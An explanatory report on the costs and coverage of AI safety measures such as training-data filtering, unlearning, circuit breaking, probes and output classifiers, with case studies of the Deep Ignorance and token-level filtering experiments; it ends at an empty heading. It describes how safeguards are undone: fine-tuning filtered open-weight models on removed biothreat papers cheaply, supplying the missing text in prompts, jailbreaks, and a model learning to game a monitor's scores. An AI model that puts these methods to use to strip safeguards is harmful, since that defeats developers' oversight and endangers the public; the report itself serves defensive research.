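# What AI safety measures cost and cover in training data, weights, activations and outputs

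## Four places to intervene and how their costs are counted

A large language model is a program that produces text and learns most of its abilities by training on text. The most capable models now write software, help to plan experiments and answer expert questions in biology, which makes them useful to vaccine researchers and possibly to someone who wants to cause an outbreak. Developers therefore add safety measures: they remove some material from the training text, train the model to decline certain requests, monitor its internal state while it runs, or check its inputs and outputs. Each measure has a cost, and none works against everything. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the available safeguards useful but imperfect and say that nobody has measured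 well how effective they are in real use.

### From raw text to a served answer

The developer starts with text, mostly from the internet, then cleans it and splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Once the model is in use, it processes each token of a request with its weights, producing activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes the next token of its answer. A developer can intervene in the training data, weights, activations or outputs. Here, "outputs" also includes the text that users send in.

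Suppose a user asks for help with making a dangerous pathogen.

At the training data stage, the developer would have acted months before anyone typed this request. Data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training, using lists of keywords, small classifiers, or both. If it works, the model has little to offer because it never learned the material. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, names two difficulties: the same papers on pathogens that might help an attacker also teach a model to assist with vaccines, and a model may piece together a dangerous answer from documents that each looked harmless. Filtering also doesn't stop a user who already has the missing text from pasting it into the request.

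After pre-training, the model's knowledge of pathogens is in its weights, and the developer can either leave it there and train the model to refuse, or try to remove it. RLHF, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, takes the first approach. Unlearning is training meant to remove the knowledge, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) points out that the term covers both removal, which aims to eliminate the influence of particular data on the model's parameters, and suppression, which only keeps information out of the answers. A user asking about the pathogen would see no difference between the two until somebody retrained the model and the suppressed knowledge returned.

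Circuit breaking is also a form of training, so it changes the weights, but its target is the activations. The developer trains the model so that its internal representations are disrupted when harmful content starts to arise, which keeps it from finishing a coherent answer about the pathogen.

Two other techniques work on the activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged. A probe is a very small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results to score, say, whether a conversation concerns biological weapons. Steering changes the activations to change the model's behaviour, for instance by adding a pattern associated with refusal. Researchers have also tried to delete whole concepts from a model's representations. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives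 "violence" as an example.

At the output stage, the developer leaves the model unchanged and adds a safety classifier, a separate model that scores the request, the answer or both. Developers can prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, or train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to build but usually costs less per request. When the score for the pathogen request is high enough, the system can withhold the answer, cut it off midway, end the session or pass the exchange to a human reviewer.

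### What a measure costs

Filtering a training set or giving a finished model another round of training uses compute only once. A classifier that checks every question and answer uses compute for as long as the service runs, and may also delay answers. In both cases, compute overhead is the extra compute as a percentage of what training or serving would have needed without the measure. Because the percentages have different bases, a 1% overhead on training is not the same amount of compute as a 1% overhead on serving.

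Labour is a separate cost. People have to write the policy on what counts as dangerous biology, label examples, rate answers and review the cases that the software flags. Bengio and colleagues describe post-training as moderately demanding in compute but highly demanding in labour, though developers are replacing part of that labour with machine-generated data. Some of this work has to be repeated for every release. For example, a probe fits the activations of one model, so a new version generally needs a new probe, even if retraining it is quick.

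The remaining drawbacks affect users. Removing a model's knowledge of virology may also make it worse at immunology. This loss of useful performance is called the alignment tax. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, such as a medical student's question about how a virus enters a cell.

Of all these, compute is the easiest to estimate from outside, because two approximations need only the size of the model and the amount of text. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. For a model with N parameters (for this purpose, its weights) and D tokens of training text:

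Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Serving compute per token ≈ 2 × N

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) sets out this counting. The 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that each weight takes part in for each token. Serving needs only this forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation because it has to find gradients for both the weights and the inputs, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weights coding model, explains. It therefore adds about four operations per weight to the forward pass's two, making six for each token.

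The training formula has since found its way into regulation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer it to companies that need to know which duties under the EU's AI Act apply to them. The European Commission works through the case of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

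6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Serving the same model takes 2 × 3.8 billion = 7.6 billion FLOP per token. An exchange of 1,000 tokens, including both question and answer, takes 7.6 × 10¹² FLOP, so the training run used as much compute as roughly ten billion such exchanges. In general, total serving compute equals training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

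The same arithmetic can be used to estimate the compute that safety measures need. Take a classifier one tenth the size of this model, with 380 million parameters. If the developer runs it once over the whole training set to decide what to remove, it uses 2 × 380 million × 3.3 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 3.3% of the training compute. If the developer instead uses it to check every token that users send and receive, it adds 10% to the compute for serving for as long as the service runs. The two uses take equal compute once the service has handled 3.3 trillion tokens, and after that checking user traffic takes more. Heavily used models do reach that volume. According to Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, total spending on running models has reached levels comparable to the cost of training them, and sometimes higher. A linear probe needs far less compute than a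 classifier. If one layer of the model has 3,000 activations per token, a probe on that layer needs about 6,000 FLOP per token, less than a millionth of what the model itself uses.

These figures are rough, and in places very rough. Both formulas leave out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, left it out because it typically made up less than 10% of the compute in models of that time. That share grows with the length of the text. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, a model 3,000 activations wide uses as much compute on attention as on everything else once the text reaches about 36,000 tokens, and a long document or an agent's working log can easily be longer than that. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, N should be the number of active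 weights.

FLOP also don't convert directly into money. A chip serving a model has to fetch the weights from memory as well as do the arithmetic, and in Erdil's model the time per token is whichever of the two takes longer. When few users share each fetch, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time, so extra operations may cost almost nothing, but a second model has its own weights that must be fetched too. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) similarly warns that its own cost formula leaves out memory and bandwidth limits that dominate for larger models.

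Official compute totals can also mislead. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% and lets companies leave out compute for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in RLHF. The declared figure can therefore omit much of the compute a developer uses for safety.

### What a measure covers

A measure may cost little because it covers little. Its coverage is the range of threats, users and forms of access against which it has any effect, regardless of how large that effect is.

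Misuse by people is a different threat from misconduct by the model itself. In the pathogen example, a person wants the harm and the model is the tool. But a model that works as an agent, taking actions with little supervision, can also do something harmful that nobody requested. A classifier that reads only users' requests can't catch this, because the request was innocent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats misuse and misalignment as separate problems. Against misalignment, it proposes training that makes the model better behaved and, as a second line of defence, monitoring and access control that can limit the damage if the training fails. Filtering out pathogen text protects against both threats on that one subject, because a model that lacks the knowledge can neither give it to a terrorist nor act on it alone. The filtering doesn't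 affect whether the model deceives its users about something else.

How people access the model matters just as much. Through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests, users see only text, and all the developer's safety measures stay in place. A fine-tuning service lets customers train the model further on their own data while the developer keeps control of the machines. With open weights, anyone can download the parameters, run them and retrain them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

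| Measure | API | Fine-tuning service | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Works, unless the user supplies the missing text | Works, unless the customer's data puts the knowledge back | Works until someone retrains the model on the missing material |
| Refusal training, unlearning, circuit breaking | Works | Further training may weaken it; the developer can screen the data and retest | Anyone can try to train it away |
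| Probes and steering | Work | The developer still runs them, but may have to refit them | Work only if the downloader chooses to run them |
| Safety classifier | Works | Works | Works only if the downloader chooses to run it |

If someone steals a closed model's weights, the right-hand column roughly applies, so a developer who never intends to publish weights may still care about that column.

The last distinction is between capability, which is what a model can do under given conditions and at a given level of competence, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. One model might be able to explain how to culture a dangerous virus but decline every time, while another might try to help but get the biology wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that, in judging risk, capability tests show what hazard exists and propensity tests show how likely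 the system is to bring it about. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that propensities will matter more as models improve, because lack of skill will prevent fewer dangerous acts.

Data filtering and unlearning usually target a model's capability, while refusal training and steering usually target its propensity. A safety classifier changes neither, so it protects only while it is screening what passes between the model and the user.

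### Four ways to fail

The most obvious failure is missing the harm. The filter misses a document, the model complies with a reworded request (called a jailbreak if someone reworded it to get the model to comply), or the classifier gives a dangerous answer a low score. A checker that sees only one part of a task at a time can also miss a harmful task split into innocent-looking parts.

The opposite error is blocking harmless requests. A developer who lowers the score at which a classifier blocks a request will catch more harm but also refuse more students. If a service receives a million requests a day, ten of them dangerous, a false refusal rate of only 0.5% blocks about 5,000 harmless requests to stop at most ten dangerous ones. Most of those harmless requests would presumably come from people who work in biology, for whom the rate could be many times the average.

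A measure that works well can also be removed. Its tamper resistance is how much retraining or editing it survives. This hardly matters when only the developer can access the weights, but it may matter more than anything else for open weights, because an attacker can work unobserved on a private copy for as long as the money lasts. Software that runs beside an open-weight model has no tamper resistance, because the attacker can leave it out.

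Finally, a measure may damage something else, most obviously related knowledge, and on dual-use subjects that loss may be unavoidable. It can also weaken other safeguards. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) lists tensions between unlearning and existing safety mechanisms as an open problem. Similarly, if a developer uses a monitor's scores to train the model, the model may learn to produce whatever scores well, which would make the monitor less reliable.

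## Deep Ignorance: removing biothreat text before training

By 2025 several AI companies had said that they remove dangerous text from their training data, but none had published precisely how they chose the text, how much they removed or what difference it made. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for biological threats. The researchers came mainly from EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training text, so the researchers could attribute any gap in knowledge to the filter.

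Deep Ignorance aimed to keep biothreat proxy knowledge out of the training data, meaning facts about viruses, genetic engineering and laboratory technique that are related to biological weapons but harmless in themselves. Using this stand-in for dangerous knowledge allowed the researchers to publish the models and most of the method, but none of their tests measures whether a model could help anyone make a weapon.

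### How the filter works

The team took examples of what the filter should look for from WMDP, a public benchmark of questions on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. WMDP's makers had also collected 24,453 biology papers that contain proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology.

The first stage searches every training document for terms on a keyword list. To build the list, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, pick out technical terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and then check each term again for relevance to biological risk. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training set without further checks. This stage clears 91.58% of the pretraining documents and needs only ordinary processors.

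The second stage is a classifier, which reviews the documents that the keyword search flagged. The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a small model for analysing text, on about 198,000 labelled documents. Because most web pages don't read like research papers, they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and they added web pages that Llama had labelled. The classifier reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a very cautious threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents.

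Training had two phases. The models first learned from 500 billion tokens of web pages, about 410 million documents. A final "annealing" phase added 50 billion tokens of better text with a much larger share of science. The two main filters differ only in how they treat this second phase:

- The strong filter has no classifier. It removes every document with two or more keywords, which comes to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents.
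- The weak filter treats the pretraining documents in the same way but lets the classifier review flagged documents in the annealing phase, where it removes 4.96%.

The team also trained a model with both filtering stages applied in both training phases. They trained every filtered model on a little of its remaining text a second time so that it also reached 550 billion tokens.

All of these filters remove a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included labelled web pages, the keyword list caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. Even with the classifier's review, the removed text included a news story about oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. Nobody knows the error rate on the real training data, because measuring it would have required labelling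 a great many documents. *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's own article on the project, concludes from the models' good general scores that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

### What the filtering cost

Training one of these models took 3.14 × 10²² FLOP. The formula 6 × N × D gives only about 2.3 × 10²², mainly because it doesn't count the extra compute the training software used to recalculate some activations to save memory. Filtering with both stages in both phases took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the actual training compute.

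O'Brien and colleagues attribute the 0.83% to the ModernBERT classifier, but their itemised account shows that running the classifier over the training data took only about 0.25% of training compute. Half of the 0.83% went on generating synthetic examples with Llama, and most of the rest on labelling documents with Llama. The weak filter took 0.61%, since it doesn't run the classifier on the 500 billion pretraining tokens. Both filters took far less than the 3.3% in the earlier worked example, largely because the keyword search passes only one document in ten to the classifier.

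Filtering's overhead is larger when measured in chip time. The filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 2,880 GPU-hours, which is about 18% of the 15,632 GPU-hours needed to train one model. To price those hours, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that renters were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026.

| | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
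|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 | about $43,000 |
| Filtering, if the chips had worked as fast as in training | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | about 130 | about $360 |
| Filtering run as it took place | | 2,880 | about $7,900 |

At the median advertised price of $3.53, all three costs would be about 29% higher.

Filtering added under 1% to the arithmetic but about 18% to the chip time. The expensive chips probably sat idle during the keyword search, which runs on ordinary processors, and a small classifier may not have kept them busy afterwards. If so, better engineering could remove much of the extra chip time. The team's whole compute contract for pretraining was $476,000, which covered every model in the comparison. A developer already planning to train a model would pay extra only for the filter.

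The examples needed to build the filter may cost more than the computing. The WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and the filter's keywords and much of its training data came from them. O'Brien's team got this material for free. A developer who wanted to filter a subject that has no such collection would have to pay experts to assemble one.

For a larger model, the compute share should fall. The cost of filtering has a fixed part, P, for preparing examples and training the classifier, and a part that grows with the number of training tokens, D. In this project P was about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the classifier used about 1.4 × 10⁸ FLOP for each token in the training set, averaged over those it never read. With N for the protected model's parameters, and the 8.32 operations per parameter and token that training really took:

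Share = (P + 1.4 × 10⁸ × D) ÷ (8.32 × N × D)

The model's size appears only in the denominator. A model with ten times the parameters, trained on the same text, would take ten times the compute to train, but filtering would take the same amount, so the share would drop from 0.83% to 0.083%. If the developer also used ten times as much text, training compute and the amount the classifier reads would both grow tenfold, but P would stay the same, so the share would drop to about 0.03%. These figures assume that the same classifier is still good enough. A more capable model might learn from passages too brief or vague for a small classifier to recognise, and its developer might then want a bigger one.

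### What the models no longer knew

Random guessing scores 25% on WMDP's four-option multiple-choice biology test, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Deep Ignorance therefore removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. It also used a second version that hid the options from the model and checked which of the four answers had the highest probability under the model as a continuation of the question. It measured general ability as the average score on four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

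| Filter | Compute for filtering | Biothreat test, multiple choice | Biothreat test, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% |
| Strong | keyword search only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% |
| Weak | 0.61% | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% |
| Both stages in both phases | 0.83% | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice, they lost roughly half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, so either some knowledge got through the filter or the models were using shortcuts in the options. The classifier mainly helped general ability. On MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, the strong filter lowered scores by 1.7 percentage points and the weak filter by only 0.1.

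The weak filter's higher general average probably doesn't mean much. Nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and scores on that test were unstable. The unfiltered model got 47% in one of the team's evaluations and 52% in another.

The separate biology score covers high-school and college biology but leaves out virology and medical genetics because they overlap too much with the biothreat questions. It therefore omits the fields where one would expect the largest alignment tax, which would affect virologists.

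The unfiltered model also had limited knowledge of biothreats. To save compute, the team trained it only until it passed 50% on the full biothreat test. It scored 43% on the 868 harder questions, while two other open models of similar size, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, score 58% and 65%. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would have in a model that people use.

### Retraining the models

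The researchers also tried to teach the models the material the filter had removed, by fine-tuning them on the WMDP papers, the source of the test questions, for 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. EleutherAI reports that the filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. Attackers had usually undone earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

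Deep Ignorance compared filtering with circuit breaking. Before any hostile fine-tuning, the two worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the answer options were hidden. Each method did better against one of the two attacks that used only the prompt. But a small amount of hostile fine-tuning returned the circuit-broken model to the level of an unprotected one.

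Circuit breaking also quickly stopped working when the team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles instead of biothreat papers, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The likely reason is that circuit breaking only suppresses biothreat knowledge, and training on almost anything can disturb that suppression. A filtered model has little such knowledge to begin with. Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, and could destroy a safeguard this way without noticing.

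The filtered models did worse against an attack on their activations, which raised their multiple-choice scores but not their scores when the answer options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack brought out test-taking tricks more than knowledge. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them more resistant to the attack.

The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the biothreat papers with wrong facts, then added the altered papers to the training data for the annealing phase. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the models' scores on the biothreat test. Perhaps even wrong biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

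The researchers also don't expect filtering to protect equally well against every kind of harm. They suspect it works for precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, but not for propensities such as toxicity.

### Supplying the missing text

A filtered model can still use biothreat information supplied in its prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 biothreat questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote based on the abstracts of WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Web search can also supply a filtered model with this kind of information.

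With circuit breaking added, filtered models mostly failed to answer correctly even when the prompt contained the answer. The filter protects against retraining, and circuit breaking protects against text in the prompt. But no combination of defences tested in Deep Ignorance withstood fine-tuning followed by giving the model the abstracts. Presumably the fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied what the filter had kept out.

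With open weights, nothing stops an attacker from taking these two steps. EleutherAI points out that a filtered model's ability to use new text could even be an advantage when the model is behind an API. A company could connect the model to a database of dual-use biology that only vetted researchers can use.

### What an attacker has to pay

By the same 6 × N × D formula, fine-tuning on 305 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.04% of the compute for the original training run. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Deep Ignorance*, put the time for their attacks at about 17 hours on two H200s, a more powerful Nvidia chip. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take this as the total for four attacks and calculate a price of about $50 for one. They think anyone with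 suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. That may be slightly too low, because the retrained models were still behind the unfiltered one when the experiment ended, but a few thousand more steps would add very little to the price.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not a lot in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run more. They argue that an attacker will be limited by data rather than compute. They point to the $200,000 that WMDP cost, and estimate that a good fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Truly dangerous text might be even harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. One of their experiments gives the argument some support. A filtered model learned less from 80,000 of the documents that their classifier had rated most hazardous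 than from the same number of tokens of WMDP papers. An attacker who simply gathers text on the right subject would therefore do worse than one with a carefully chosen collection.

A sceptic might object to relying on the $200,000 figure, though, because part of that money paid for writing and checking test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The papers are published research, so the expense is in knowing which ones to pick, and once somebody has made a good selection, others can copy it for free. The researchers say that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset affects the result.

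Filtering gives little protection when the missing data are easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models to predict protein sequences and left out all viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected the rest. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing sequences from a standard protein database and recovered the lost ability for at most about $80 of chip time, even for the largest model.

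A filtered model may also need far fewer than 300 million tokens to recover, depending on what counts as recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text from the training data of models with up to one billion parameters. The largest needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This is probably an easier standard than answering exam questions, because a model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style. Still, the result suggests that a model can regain part of what a filter removes with very little training.

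Glarou and Jaggi also made recovery harder by adding, after every 50 ordinary training steps, one step that pushed the model away from predicting some of the removed medical documents. The largest model then needed 2.1 million tokens to catch up, which is about 20 times as many but still a small dataset. Its performance on general text hardly suffered, though its performance on biology questions fell somewhat further than with filtering alone.

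### O'Brien's reassessment

When the preprint came out, Casper said in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim was stronger than the experiments supported, since the filtered models did improve with further training. EleutherAI was more careful and claimed only resistance, which it hoped would be enough against attackers with little data.

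In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that filtering alone is insufficient to make open-weight models safe, because attackers can fine-tune them on the relevant data or put it in the prompt. Deep Ignorance had already described both weaknesses, but he worried that it had been too optimistic overall. He thought it should have concentrated on how an attacker would get round filtering instead of setting out to show what filtering could do.

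A footnote in the preprint by O'Brien and colleagues played down attacks that use a search tool, on the grounds that a person with the same tool could find the information without the model. O'Brien now considers this a mistake that came from thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. As a counterexample, he said that he knows how to program but still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. In the same way, a model might be very useful to someone who already has the right papers, because it can work through them and act on what they contain.

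The new argument isn't based on a new experiment with the filtered models. Those models could not have settled the question, because they are small, were not trained as assistants or agents, and answered only multiple-choice questions. But if O'Brien is right about agents, the open-book result becomes the most important one in the paper, and it gets more worrying as models become better at using what they read.

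O'Brien still thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time, though he doesn't expect it to keep working as models improve. He complains that developers of open-weight models have barely begun to invest in even this, the simplest measure. In his view, a lasting solution would be an open model that cannot learn the dangerous material or reason about it, even when given the text. He thinks building one will take new science more than scaling up known techniques.

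## Token-level filtering and Kimi K3.1 Pro: does filtering hold at scale?

Deep Ignorance tested models of only one size, so it could not show whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. In 2026, filtering worked better as model size increased across a series of small research models. But it only slightly reduced the skill the developer was targeting in a commercial model about 400 times the size of those in Deep Ignorance.

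### Hiding single tokens

Deep Ignorance kept or discarded whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens instead. When an otherwise harmless page contains dangerous facts, a document filter must either keep those facts or discard a lot of good text. Models can also learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents.

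Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed compute budget.

The researchers tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. In loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the training program doesn't adjust the model based on its prediction of that token. The model isn't trained to produce medical text, but it can still use the token as context when predicting the harmless words that follow. In token removal, the program also replaces the token in the input with a blank placeholder. This makes the surrounding text less coherent but gives the model less to learn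 from.

Both methods require labels showing which tokens are medical, and no large collection of text labelled this way existed. To make one, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Only a few features are active on any one token. They used a ready-made autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for Google's open-weight model Gemma 2 9B. One language model wrote a description of each feature, a second picked out the medical ones, and 600 remained after a check on the quality of the descriptions.

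A token counted as medical if at least two of the 600 features were far more active on it than usual (four standard deviations above their average). The label then spread to neighbouring tokens on which at least one medical feature was active at all. This second rule lets the filter catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Running a nine-billion-parameter model over an entire training set would take too much compute, so the researchers used these labels to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens. It consists of a linear probe and two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left. Both directions matter because the words on either side of "virus" may be needed to tell whether it belongs to medicine or computer security. The probe scores each token from the activations of both models.

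The classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 on web pages kept back for testing. F1 combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens the classifier flags, and a perfect score is 1. A probe on ModernBERT-Large, the model behind the Deep Ignorance classifier, scored 0.812.

Rathi and Radford say token filtering adds little compute at scale, but it added a fair amount for their own models. The final classifier has 224 million parameters, apparently in each of its two halves. If so, by the usual formulas, training both halves took about 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and running them over the largest model's 36 billion tokens took another 3.2 × 10¹⁹. Together that is about a fifth of the 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP needed to train the largest model. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, running the same classifier would add only about 0.15%, and the compute for training the classifier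 once would be negligible. The classifier has to process every token, whereas Deep Ignorance used a keyword search first, so its classifier had to process only one document in ten.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The main result of the paper is an effective compute slowdown. Rathi and Radford measured each filtered model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token, on medical research papers. They then worked out how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict those papers equally well:

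Effective compute slowdown = training compute of the filtered model ÷ training compute of an unfiltered model with the same loss on medical text

A slowdown of 10 means that, as far as medicine is concerned, nine tenths of the training compute achieved nothing.

For the models with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Dividing the largest model's 3.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP by 7,000 leaves 5.6 × 10¹⁶, enough to train an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters at the same ratio of text to parameters. After document filtering, the 1.8-billion-parameter model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model of 330 million parameters. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and token filtering had a larger effect than document filtering at every size.

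The 7,000 figure is less reliable than the 30 figure. Rathi and Radford estimated the unfiltered compute from a line through the results of their unfiltered models. If the smallest of these had 61 million parameters, it used only about 870 times less compute than the largest, so the 7,000 figure seems to depend on extending the line well past its last data point.

Loss also overstates how well their method works, as they partly acknowledge, because the training program directly prevents the model from practising medical words. Without that practice, the model will predict medical papers badly even if it could work out some of the medicine.

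They therefore also trained the largest models to answer questions. On two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States, the filtered models scored around chance. The token-filtered models did worse than the document-filtered one on the American questions and on the medical parts of MMLU, but the difference was much smaller than 30 against 7,000. On consumer health questions, the token-filtered models often produced fluent nonsense or repeated themselves. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A language model acting as judge rated their answers correct less often than the unfiltered model's, by a factor of 10 according to one part of the paper and up to 20 according to another.

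Filtering slightly lowered the score in biology but didn't change scores in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects. Rathi and Radford also compared token filters with document filters in models of 521 million parameters, at settings that removed from 3% to 50% of all tokens. When both kinds of filter reduced performance in medicine by the same amount, token filtering consistently did less damage to performance in biology. This matters most for developers who are short of good text, because document filters discard harmless pages that the model could have learned from.

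### Undoing the filter, and teaching the model to refuse

To test tamper resistance, Rathi and Radford retrained their filtered models on medical papers until each model predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered one. They did the same with a model that had gone through RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, the RMU model needed the fewest tokens to catch up. Models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many, with loss masking 3 times, and with token removal 13 times.

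These ratios compare the defences with one another, but they don't show that filtering gets harder to undo as models grow. As a share of pre-training compute, larger models needed less retraining to recover, whichever defence they had, though RMU weakened faster than filtering. A developer who scales up therefore gets a model that knows less of the filtered subject relative to its size, but an attacker can restore that knowledge with a smaller fraction of its pre-training compute.

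Developers could use the same ease of retraining to offer a filtered model to the public and a full version to vetted specialists. Rathi and Radford found that filtering achieves most of its effect early in training, so a developer could teach the removed material back to a finished model without starting again. They expect retraining to remain quite expensive for an adversary. That presumably depends on the adversary lacking the removed text, since anyone who had it could do much the same as the developer.

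One worry about filtering is that a model may need to know a subject to recognise questions it should refuse. Earlier studies found that models that had seen less toxic language were harder to train to respond properly to it. Rathi and Radford tested the idea by training their largest chat models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary ones. The model with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

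Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to separate words it was trained to predict from words it wasn't. That is easier than judging toxicity, where the same words appear in harmless and harmful sentences. Consistent with this, simple probes on the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others nearly as well as probes on the unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything in the filtered subject, but probably not to answer questions about one branch and refuse those about another.

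### How much bad labels matter

The classifier's output differed from the autoencoder's labels on about 11% of tokens, and the labels also contained mistakes. To see how much errors matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. The first few added errors made filtering much worse, and further errors did less and less harm. Improving an already good classifier may therefore be worthwhile.

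A developer with only a poor classifier can lower its threshold to filter more aggressively. This removes nearly all the medical text and much harmless text, but some harmless text on every subject survives, and a large enough model can learn those subjects from what is left. In experiments with models of up to 521 million parameters, aggressive filtering brought larger models closer to knowing little medicine and a lot about everything else. It also made models of any given size worse overall, so the developer needs extra training compute to make up for the poor labels.

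Labels for individual tokens may not be necessary. When the researchers gave every token the label of its sentence or document, the filters were only slightly worse, although the gap grew in larger models. A large token classifier trained on a small one's labels also became more accurate than the small one, while a large document classifier trained the same way became less accurate than its small teacher. These results are encouraging for subjects such as weapons research, where good labels are hard to get, but all of the experiments used medicine, a subject in which the labelling models were already far more capable than the models being trained.

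### Kimi K3.1 Pro

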